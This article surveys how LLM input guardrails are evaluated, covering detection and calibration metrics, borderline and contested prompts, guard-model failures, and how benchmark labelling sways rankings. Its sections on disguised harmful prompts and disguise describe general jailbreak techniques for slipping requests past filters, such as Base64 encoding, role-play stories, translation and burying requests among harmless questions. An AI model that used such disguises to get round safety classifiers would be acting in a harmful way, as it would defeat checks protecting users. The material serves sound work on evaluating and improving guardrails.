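# Borderline Prompts and the Ranking of LLM Input Guardrails

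## What an input guardrail decides and which prompts are borderline

An input guardrail is a classifier that screens a user's prompt before a large language model answers it. It outputs a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe", and the application acts on that verdict, most simply by blocking unsafe prompts. The component that produces the verdict is called the guard model and is often a small language model itself. Developers use guardrails in addition to training the main model to refuse harmful requests, partly because they can update and monitor a separate filter without changing the main model.

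The better guard models make mistakes, and differ from one another, mainly on borderline prompts, which lie near the line between what an application allows and what it blocks. They rarely misjudge a request for pipe-bomb instructions or a cake recipe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from Astroware AI, describes borderline prompts as the hard part of the job. Words about weapons, malware or self-harm appear in dangerous requests, but also in journalism, legal analysis, security work and victim support.

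### Where the guardrail sits and what it reads

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts them by whether they act before the main model receives the prompt, while it is generating, or after it has produced a response. An input guardrail acts before, so the operator doesn't have to run the main model on a blocked prompt. An output guardrail checks the response instead, and can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Some products use both.

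In the HaloGuard design, the guard model supplies a safety signal, and the application decides whether to block the prompt, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or pass it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a tool for a regulated industry can therefore run the same guard model and block different prompts.

The guard model usually receives only the prompt, with no information about who is asking, why, or what the main model would answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven language models, of which 1,535 are harmful. The harmful responses came from 509 prompts. Only 18 of those prompts drew a harmful response from all seven models, and most drew one from only a few. Whether a request leads to harm therefore depends a good deal on the model that receives it, so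 an input guardrail can classify a request correctly and still block a prompt that the main model would have handled safely.

### The main types

Specialised guard models are language models that developers have trained further on examples of safe and unsafe text. Meta's Llama Guard established the common design, in which a model classifies text against a list of risk categories. Guard models tend to be small. The two HaloGuard models have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the largest open guard in the HaloGuard report's comparison has 27 billion.

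Moderation services do the same job remotely, on the provider's machines. OpenAI runs a free one that accepts text and images. Developers use its results to filter content, send requests for review, or act against accounts that keep submitting flagged material.

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a prompt is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared general models, given very simple instructions, with five commercial guardrails, and the general models consistently did better. Its follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems and found no significant difference between the best general models and the best specialised guardrails in detecting direct harmful prompts. The specialised Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B was faster, however, taking 0.19 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.72 for gpt-oss-120b, a general model.

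Some systems fall in between. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) have had extra training for safety classification, but they apply a policy written by the developer at run time, so the developer can change the policy without retraining them. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform this approach, and that reasoning over a policy takes time and computing power.

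### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Every comparison of guard models rests on a handful of rates, and one invented example is enough to define them. Suppose a guard model screens 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The **detection rate** is the share of harmful prompts that the guard model flags, here 90%. Many papers call it recall or the true-positive rate. The **miss rate** is the rest, 10%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that the guard model flags, here 20%. (Some authors report specificity instead, the share of harmless prompts let through, which is 80%.)

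**Precision** starts from the flags. The guard model raised 110 of them and 90 were correct, so precision is 90/110, or 82%. **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

which comes to 0.86. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a guard model cannot earn a high F1 by excelling at one and failing at the other. The 80 harmless prompts that passed correctly appear nowhere in the formula.

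The verdict usually comes from a numerical score. OpenAI's service, for instance, returns a score for each category of harm along with a yes-or-no flag. The **threshold** is the score above which the guardrail flags a prompt. Raising it reduces false positives but misses more harmful prompts. Suppose a higher threshold makes the guard model above flag 75 harmful and 4 harmless prompts. Its detection rate drops from 90% to 75%, and its false-positive rate from 20% to 4%. F1 barely changes, from 0.86 to 0.84, though users would notice the difference at once.

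Last, the **base rate** is the share of all prompts that are harmful. It is 50% in the table but much lower in ordinary traffic. ToxicChat is a test set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, and about 7% of them are toxic, according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that base rate, 1,000 prompts would include 70 harmful ones. The guard model from the table, at its original threshold, would correctly flag 63 of them and wrongly flag 186 of the 930 harmless prompts. Its detection rate and false-positive rate are unchanged, but the lower base rate reduces precision from 82% to 25% and F1 from 0.86 to 0.39.

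### Three kinds of borderline prompt

"Borderline" covers prompts that are hard for quite different reasons.

**Contested prompts** are those on which informed people disagree or reasonable policies differ. One example is a request for a steamy love scene between two consenting adults. Artificial Analysis gave this request as an example of a safe prompt in the general safety policy it wrote for some of the models in its comparison. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, sets out a policy whose sexual content category covers any sexual imagery, references or descriptions. Under that wording, the love scene looks like a violation, or at least a candidate for Qwen3Guard's in-between label, "controversial". Neither policy is mistaken, because the first might suit a fiction-writing tool and the second a homework app.

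More careful labelling does not remove this kind of disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons why people disagree when they label safety data. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, which better training or quality control can fix. The policy may be ambiguous: a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether one may quote such language to teach about it. Or annotators may hold different views of what harm is. Disagreements are usually settled by majority vote, which gives every prompt a label in all three cases, but where the policy is ambiguous or values differ, the label only shows which side had more votes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, avoids this problem in its *Metrics Description* by sorting prompts by harm severity and disguise and leaving the borderline ones out of the main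 score because there is no consensus on them.

**Hard benign prompts** resemble harmful ones but are clearly harmless to anyone who understands them. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the standard collection, contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how best to gut a fish. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts written with as few changes as possible, so "kill a Python process" (stop a running computer program) is paired with "kill a person".

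A benign prompt can resemble a harmful one in its form as well as its words. Waibl and colleagues took 100 plainly benign requests and disguised them as jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, using tricks such as role-play and odd encodings. They kept the benign label because they held that a guardrail should respond to harmful intent, not to a suspicious format. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* shows how much effort developers now put into borderline prompts. Of its roughly 1.26 million records, 602,769 are harmless prompts close to a policy boundary, compared with 440,545 harmful ones.

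**Disguised harmful prompts** are harmful requests whose wording or framing hides their purpose. For example, the policy from Artificial Analysis classes a request for someone's home address as unsafe when the user has only a phone number. A user could disguise that request by writing it in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like gibberish, or by asking for a short story in which a detective reads out the real address. If the model complies, the user still gets the address. Waibl and colleagues built their jailbreak set by applying 13 disguising techniques to 620 plain harmful requests and the 100 benign ones. These techniques included translating the request into a less widely used language and burying it in a list of harmless questions. Because they knew whether each original request was harmful, they also knew how to label the disguised version.

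What an error means depends on which of these kinds of prompt is involved. Flagging the question about the Python process is a false positive under any operator's policy. Letting through a Base64 request for a stranger's address is a miss, because the correct label is clear and the guard model failed to recover the evidence for it. Flagging the love scene is an error under one policy and correct under another. A benchmark must still give the love scene a single label, so the score on that prompt measures how well the guard model's policy matches the benchmark's.

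The labels given to contested prompts can have a large effect on a guard model's scores. Suppose 10 of the 20 harmless prompts flagged in the table were contested, and a stricter benchmark labeled them harmful. The model's output would be the same for every prompt, but it would now have correctly flagged 100 of 110 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 10 of 90 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate would drop from 20% to 11%, and its F1 would rise from 0.86 to 0.91.

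Developers of guard models often make this point in defence of their own models. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its model's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels, and the HaloGuard report concludes that most of the harmful prompts its model seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmark. Both may well be right, but the developers are judging disagreements between their own product and a test, so they have an interest in the outcome.

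In practice the kinds also overlap. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected difficult prompts by running a set of classifiers over a public safety dataset and keeping the prompts whose estimated probability of harm lay between 0.35 and 0.65. The dataset marks 70.1% of those as adversarial, so disguise accounts for much of the difficulty. The researchers then asked people to work out from the prompt alone what the user wanted and whether it was harmful. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and their labels matched the dataset's for 72% of the prompts. Whoever disguised a prompt knows its label, but an annotator who sees only the text may be unable to recover it. In a test, the prompt then behaves much like a contested one.

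### Why the rankings matter

People choose guard models by comparing published scores, and the choice is confusing. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 models for practitioners unsure which one to pick, and offers its ranking as guidance for live products. Vendors pay attention to these rankings too. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that the company's models held six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several guard models in it, though Artificial Analysis describes the analysis as independent.

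The test prompts determine whether such a ranking separates the candidates. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline content from their test of direct prompts, and the three leaders were statistically tied, with detection rates between 92.9% and 94.9% and false-positive rates of at most 1.7%. False-positive rates differed much more on benign requests in jailbreak wrappers. Dedicated jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors had a median rate of 50.4%, against 14.2% for general language models. These detectors were mostly different products from the guard models in the direct test.

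## Why classifiers fail on borderline prompts

Guard models usually fail on borderline prompts because they give harmful and harmless ones similar scores, so no threshold separates the two well. Better training can remove some of the causes but not all of them, because the text of a prompt sometimes lacks the information needed to tell whether it is harmful.

### Overlapping scores

Suppose a guard model's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow another of the same width around a higher average. The threshold lies midway between the two averages. The error rate then depends only on *d*, the distance between them:

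error rate = Φ(−d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. On plain prompts the averages might be 4 apart, and the guard model would then get 2.3% of each group wrong. On borderline prompts the averages might be only 0.5 apart, and the error rate would be 40%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Moving the threshold doesn't rescue the second case. If the operator will accept a false-positive rate of 5%, the guard model still detects nearly every plain harmful prompt, but only about one borderline harmful prompt in eight:

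| Distance between averages | Error rate at the midpoint | Detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 99% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 13% |

A few borderline prompts can therefore produce most of the errors. If one prompt in ten is borderline (0.5 apart) and the rest are plain (4 apart), the error rate at the midpoint is 6.1%, and about two-thirds of the errors come from the borderline prompts. Real scores do not follow bell curves, but the same reasoning applies because a threshold uses only the order of the scores.

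### Information the text lacks

The parent of a nine-year-old, a police examiner with a warrant, and a stalker might all ask, "How can I see the messages on another person's phone?" A guard model whose only input is this text must give all three the same verdict.

Suppose a share *p* of the people who send a given text mean harm. Blocking the text is wrong for the 1 − *p* who don't, and allowing it is wrong for the *p* who do, so the lowest possible error rate on that text is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. If 30% of the senders mean harm, even the best possible classifier is wrong about 30% of senders. The average of this minimum over all texts is called the Bayes error, and only information beyond the text can lower it.

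The missing facts include intent, profession and deployment. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) note in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* that prompt safety often depends on culture, region or organisation, since laws, norms and internal policies differ. Human readers also lack these facts, as did the annotators in the study by Ferrao and colleagues.

An operator can supply some of the missing context, such as a written policy, the earlier turns of the conversation, or the application's information about the account. Users can also state their profession in the prompt, but a stalker could falsely claim to be a police examiner.

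### Reliance on surface words

Often the text does settle the matter and the guard model still gets it wrong, because it leans too heavily on individual words. Such words are good evidence in the training data. Islam and Surdeanu measure how one-sided a word's use is with

|c_safe − c_unsafe| / (c_safe + c_unsafe)

where the two counts record how often the word appears in safe and unsafe contexts. If "kill" appears 10 times in safe contexts and 90 times in unsafe ones, it scores 0.8. A model that flagged every prompt containing "kill" would be right nine times out of ten on such data, and wrong about every question on killing a computer process. Islam and Surdeanu use the measure to strengthen the training signal for words in their usual sense, and switch it off where the context reverses that sense.

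A very simple test of this weakness dates from October 2024. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, examined nine guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the nine classify prompts: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two Aegis-Guard models from NVIDIA, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers gave each of these a prompt consisting of a single space, then a prompt consisting of the single word "unsafe", and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the verdict "safe":

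| Guard model | Blank prompt | "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |

The word "unsafe" contains no request, but it lowered the probability in all six models and changed the verdicts of two, Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Permissive. Aegis-Guard Defensive had already classed the blank prompt as unsafe, and WildGuard's probability hardly changed. The test is crude because "unsafe" is also one of Llama Guard's two possible answers, so part of the shift may have nothing to do with harm.

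Newer guard models show a milder version of the problem. In September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran eight of them on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing trigger words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Every flag on this set is a false positive. The prompts fall into three groups of 113, by number of trigger words, and the table gives the number of false positives in each group:

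| Guard model | 1 trigger word | 2 trigger words | 3 trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| NemoGuard (NVIDIA) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granite Guardian's false-positive rate rises from 1.8% to 10.6%. The other models' counts are small enough that any single increase could be luck, but all six models that produced false positives produced the most on prompts with three trigger words. The three-trigger prompts may also be harder for some other reason, since they are different prompts and not the same ones with words added.

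Words about violence cause more false flags than words about prompt injection. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard model 20% in strict mode, and a small Granite Guardian model 72%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged 2%, but its average F1 on the study's other datasets was 0.36, so it probably flags too few prompts of any kind.

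To see how guard models reach a verdict, the researchers showed them each prompt a tenth at a time, using XSTest, a collection of hard benign prompts and their unsafe counterparts. The unsafe score often jumped from low to near its maximum as soon as a suspicious fragment appeared. In one example, moving the phrase "credit card details" to a different place in the prompt could reverse the verdict. Lek and colleagues blame the usual training method, which rewards a guard model only for predicting the verdict. The model can rely on any feature that separates the training examples, and training doesn't push it to account for the rest of the prompt.

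Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how probable the words of the prompt are under each label:

score = log p(prompt | unsafe) − log p(prompt | safe)

LLaDA-Guard flags a prompt if its score is above zero. Every word contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase should carry less weight. The model flagged 12% of PHTest, fewer than WildGuard or Qwen3Guard but more than Llama Guard 3 or 4. When the same trained model predicted the verdict directly, its F1 on XSTest was almost unchanged, at 0.886 against 0.888. The new scoring method therefore did little for hard benign prompts, at least on XSTest, although the new training may have helped both versions.

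### Disguise

A guard model that relies on familiar words and phrasings will miss harmful requests that avoid them. Rewording or encoding a request lowers detection because it removes the features the model learned to recognise without changing the request's purpose.

Even innocent paraphrasing can change the safety score a guard model gives a text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found this effect in its tests, and the scores of smaller models varied more. The tests used chatbot replies, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts.

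Training on disguised prompts helps a great deal. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) introduced a guard model called ARBITER. A version trained on WildGuardMix, which contains jailbreaks, detected 96.2% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a large set of jailbreaks. The researchers call this test out-of-domain because the two datasets are different. But several of the same people built both, and a completely new kind of disguise might be harder to detect.

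The same test shows that a high detection rate can hide a high false positive rate. AprielGuard, another recent guard model, also detected 96% of the harmful prompts, but it flagged 31% of the harmless ones, compared with 7.6% for ARBITER. A guard model can learn to treat elaborate role-play or odd formatting as a sign of harm, so it flags many harmless prompts along with the disguised attacks they resemble.

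### Overconfidence

Many guard models produce confidence scores that are nearly as high when they are wrong as when they are right. Operators therefore can't reliably use low confidence to decide which prompts to send to a human reviewer.

A guard model built on a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. Converting the two logits into a probability gives

p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe))

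The model's confidence is the probability of whichever verdict it chose. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

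ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a guard model gives 80 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 64 of them right. Its accuracy in that bin is 80%, which is 15 points below its confidence. It gives another 20 verdicts at 65% confidence and gets 12 right, so its accuracy there is 60%, a gap of 5 points. Its ECE is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13%.

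Liu and colleagues (2024) consider an expected calibration error (ECE) above 10% poor. On ordinary prompt datasets, all six models averaged above that. WildGuard was best at 14.4%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 16.1%, and the original Llama Guard was worst at 28.5%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on a set of plainly harmful requests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, WildGuard, Llama Guard and Llama Guard 3 gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

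Calibration was much worse on jailbreak prompts, with ECE ranging from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for Llama Guard. An ECE as high as Llama Guard's suggests that the model was usually confident in wrong answers. To test whether prompt length was responsible, the researchers split the jailbreak prompts by length and tested the three Llama Guard versions on each group. ECE was slightly lower on the longest prompts than on the shortest, which suggests that the disguise itself caused the poor calibration.

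Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides both logits by the same number, chosen on a separate set of labelled prompts. This lowers the model's confidence without changing its verdicts. When Liu and colleagues chose the number using XSTest, Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and Llama Guard 3's did not change. Choosing it on 100 examples from the same source as the test worked better, reducing Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix from 28.6% to 19.9%. At best, temperature scaling gives the operator a more accurate measure of how much the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap. It cannot separate the overlapping prompts, because it leaves all prompts in the same order.

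Newer guard models are not clearly better calibrated. Across seven datasets of prompts and replies, Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, against 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, released in 2024. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest, at 8.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the higher ones from the 2024 study, which gives Llama Guard 3 an ECE of 13.9% on XSTest, where the newer study gives 7.7%.

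Good calibration on one set of hard benign prompts is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. In the newer study, WildGuard's ECE was 3.3% on XSTest and 23.8% on PHTest. A developer who checked only XSTest would conclude that WildGuard's confidence was reliable on harmless prompts with alarming words.

### Misses and false positives, old and new

On standard test sets, the older guard models missed harmful prompts far more often than they blocked harmless ones, although complaints about guardrails often concern blocked harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues broke down the errors of the three Llama Guard versions and found that every version had a higher miss rate than false-positive rate, usually several times higher, on all five prompt datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts. They interpreted this as overconfidence in the verdict "safe".

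More recent results differ. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a general language model, to write out its reasoning before giving a safety verdict. The table compares that model and ARBITER with the Llama Guards. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the miss rate.

| Guard model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
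| Llama Guard (2023) | 8.4% / 28.9% | 1.4% / 53.0% | 2.4% / 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 8.2% / 27.4% | 3.1% / 62.7% | 3.6% / 43.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 9.2% / 21.5% | 5.0% / 50.0% | 4.4% / 34.9% |
| Llama 3 8B with reasoning (2025) | 24.8% / 4.8% | 6.7% / 11.6% | 7.9% / 11.7% |
| ARBITER (2026) | not reported | 5.2% / 12.2% | 6.2% / 13.7% |

Part of the change comes from flagging more prompts. On OpenAI's dataset, the 2025 model misses few harmful prompts but flags a quarter of the harmless ones. The progress on ToxicChat is real, however, because ARBITER misses a quarter as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard 3 at about the same false-positive rate, which lowering the threshold alone would not usually achieve. The WildGuardMix scores overstate how well both newer models perform, because their training data included prompts from the same source.

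Unlike on the other four datasets in the 2024 study, the original Llama Guard's two error rates were nearly equal on XSTest. It flagged 15.2% of the harmless prompts and missed 17.0% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2.8% of the harmless prompts but missed 18.0% of the harmful ones.

### Larger models and models that reason

Some of these failures may occur because the classifier is small or answers without reasoning. A larger model, or one that reasons before it answers, should do better when the prompt contains enough context to settle the question.

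Larger classifiers seem to handle hard benign prompts better, though not in every model family. Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate on PHTest falls from 32% with 0.6 billion parameters to 24% with 4 billion and 20% with 8 billion. ShieldGemma shows no such trend.

A guard model's size matters little on prompts like those in its training data. Islam and Surdeanu's guard model, with only 304 million parameters, reached an F1 of 0.875 on AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. An 8-billion-parameter guard model trained on the same dataset reached 0.868. On WildGuardMix, which neither model was trained on, the larger model did better, with 0.821 against 0.790. Size may therefore help most when prompts differ from the training examples.

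The evidence on whether reasoning helps is more divided. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model twice on the same data, once to write out its reasoning before the verdict and once to give the verdict alone. Both versions had an average F1 of 0.814 across tests of prompts and replies. Regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the model's answer was mostly determined before it started to reason. Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning.

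Chegini and colleagues, who mostly used larger models, found that reasoning improved accuracy but also made the errors more confident. In one example, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless prompt rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Confident errors are a problem for an operator who wants very few false positives, because raising the threshold no longer removes them. At a false-positive rate of at most 1%, their trained safety classifier detected 40.0% of harmful content without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

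Dual-hypothesis reasoning is meant to prevent this early commitment by making the guard model argue both sides. ARBITER, the main example, writes the strongest plausible case that the prompt is harmless and, separately, the strongest plausible case that it is harmful. It then compares the two, states which is stronger, and outputs a verdict with the words it flags as unsafe. Each case is limited to 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the comparison to 40.

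Islam and colleagues also changed how training weights errors. Ordinary training averages the error over all the output tokens, so a mistake in the one-word verdict has little effect when the reasoning is dozens of tokens long. Their method averages the error within each part of the output, then gives the verdict ten times the weight of the reasoning.

The version of ARBITER trained on WildGuardMix did well on XSTest, with a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 3.0%. It is less clear that this is due to dual-hypothesis reasoning, in which the model argues both sides. The researchers trained several variants on three datasets and tested each on all three, giving nine comparisons. With ordinary training, dual-hypothesis reasoning produced a lower F1 than no reasoning in eight of the nine. With the new training method, it did better in eight of nine than a model given ordinary training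 and no reasoning. They did not try the new method without reasoning, so much of the gain may come from the training method. The fairest test compares dual-hypothesis reasoning with simpler reasoning under the same new method, and dual-hypothesis reasoning did better in seven of nine comparisons, mostly by small margins.

ARBITER's verdict does not always agree with its reasoning. Two annotators read its reasoning on 200 prompts from AEGIS2.0 and found that the comparison of the two cases agreed with the final verdict about 85% of the time. The comparison matched the correct label for about 80% of these prompts, while the verdicts were right about 86% of the time on the full test set. An operator who reads the reasoning to learn why a prompt was blocked will therefore sometimes be misled.

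Reasoning also takes time. ARBITER needed 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a version without reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), a later paper by the same team, reports a matching time for batches of 50, but 9.8 seconds for a prompt processed on its own. It also introduces LR-Guard, which replaces the written reasoning with 32 learned tokens that the model processes all at once. LR-Guard takes 0.5 seconds for a single prompt and has similar results on XSTest, with a false-positive rate of 4.0% and a miss rate of 4.5%. If most of the benefit remains without written reasoning, the wording of that reasoning was probably not essential.

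None of these methods can supply an intent that the prompt does not reveal. Na puts this in terms of information theory. If a model generates its reasoning R from the prompt X alone, then R carries no information about the correct label Y beyond what X already contains:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

Reasoning can still help a model work out the label, as Na acknowledges, because the model may otherwise fail to use everything in the prompt. A larger model may also estimate more accurately who usually asks a given question. But for the question about another person's phone, ARBITER could write equally convincing cases for the parent and the stalker, and the text would not show which of them was asking.

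The prompt may also leave out the operator's policy. The version of ARBITER that did so well on XSTest flagged 38.5% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, while a version trained on ToxicChat flagged 12.6% of the same prompts and missed more of the harmful ones. Both versions reason in the same way, but their training labels used different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

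## Deciding which borderline prompts count as harmful

To score a guard model, a tester needs an answer key that lists which prompts the model should flag. Clear-cut prompts are easy to label. When a prompt is contested, benchmark builders can leave it out, force it into "safe" or "unsafe", put it in a third class, or label it against a written policy. This choice can move a guard model from first place to last in the ranking.

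### How much annotators disagree

Ferrao and colleagues had six university students label difficult prompts on a four-point scale: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful. Their published examples show how personal these judgements are. A request for an insult about someone's hairy back was labelled "completely harmful" and a request for a comedy sketch that uses misdirection about refugees was labelled "uncertain harmful", but many people would swap those labels.

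After the researchers merged the scale into two classes, 15.2% of all prompts changed from safe in the dataset's original labels to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. A guard model that reproduced the students' labels perfectly would get all of these prompts wrong under the original labels, so a gap of a few points between two guard models on such prompts means little. The new labels seem to be better, though the gain is small given that more than a quarter of the labels changed. A model trained on them reached a mean F1 of 0.811 on held-out data, against 0.800 with the original labels for the same prompts.

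People seem to agree more about which content is worse than about where harm begins. In *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark of harms to disabled people, four annotators rated how harmful each prompt was. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. When annotators gave model responses a yes-or-no label, Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.31. To give a yes-or-no label, each annotator has to apply a personal cut-off, and these cut-offs differ.

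Disagreement can also come from the question the annotators answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people judged whether whole exchanges, prompt and response together, were harmful. They agreed on 92.6% of them. Most exchanges were harmless, so two people labelling at random at the same rates would already have agreed on about 78%, and kappa corrects for this:

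κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.66

When the same two people judged the prompts alone, they matched the dataset's labels on only 61% and 57% of exchanges. Both sets of labels could still be right, because most of the mismatches were harmful prompts that had received safe responses. Oesterling and colleagues note that many safety datasets give each pair of prompt and response a single label. A tester who scores an input guardrail on such labels will count many correct flags as false positives.

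Borderline prompts are still hard to label when a language model does the labelling. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators. Agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for tricky or ambiguous prompts.

Oesterling and colleagues study why annotators disagree by reconstructing each annotator's rule from the labels alone. They record which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fit a simple model for each annotator that predicts "unsafe" from those concepts. These models reproduced more than 80% of the labels given by language models, and comparing the fitted models shows which concepts one annotator treats as harmful and another ignores. On DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings, the method also revealed systematic differences between demographic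 groups that a majority vote would hide. They concede that disagreement caused by an unclear policy is hard to distinguish from disagreement over values, since clarifying a policy often means taking a side.

### Leaving contested prompts out

Leaving out contested prompts gives the most trustworthy labels. If everyone agrees on whether a prompt is harmful, a wrong verdict is clearly the guard model's error. Waibl and colleagues left out contested prompts in their test of direct prompts.

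A benchmark that drops contested prompts loses the ones on which guard models differ most. Suppose two guard models each judge 95% of 900 plain prompts correctly. On 100 contested prompts, labelled according to one operator's policy, the first is right 80 times and the second 50 times. If the tester drops the contested prompts, the models tie. If the tester keeps them, the first makes 65 errors in total and the second makes 95, so that operator should buy the first.

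Excluding disputed cases can also change the base rate of harm. The *DisaBench* annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 prompt-response pairs. Among the pairs they agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. A fifth person then ruled on the disputed pairs and called 57 of them (40%) harmful, which raised the overall share to 23.6%. Dropping the disputed pairs would have removed a much larger share of the harmful cases than of the harmless ones.

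Even a dataset built from borderline prompts can lose its most ambiguous ones before anyone runs a guard model on it. Ferrao and colleagues let their annotators mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical or too ambiguous to label reliably. They dropped 222 of 1,946 annotations, most of them because an annotator had marked the prompt for removal.

### Forcing a yes or no

An answer key that labels each prompt either harmful or harmless matches the final decision most guardrails make, and it lets a tester score every guard model on every prompt. But someone has to decide which borderline prompts count as harmful, and a different decision can change how the models rank.

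The study of 14 open guard models by Harsh and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They combined four public datasets into a test set of 79,331 prompts, keeping material on violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation:

| Source | Prompts | Harmful in the key | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 31,583 | Automated toxicity score above 0.5 |
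| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 11,553 | Human annotators |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 154 | All harmful by design |
| HarmBench | 103 | 103 | All harmful by design |

RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, supplies 85% of the prompts and all of the harmless ones. Its labels come from Perspective, an automated service that scores text for several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if the highest of its seven scores exceeded 0.5.

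Each of those scores is the average of the opening's score and its continuation's score, although the guard models were given only the opening. For example, an opening that scores 0.2 and a continuation that scores 0.9 average 0.55, which counts as harmful. A guard model that lets this mild opening through is marked as having missed a harmful prompt.

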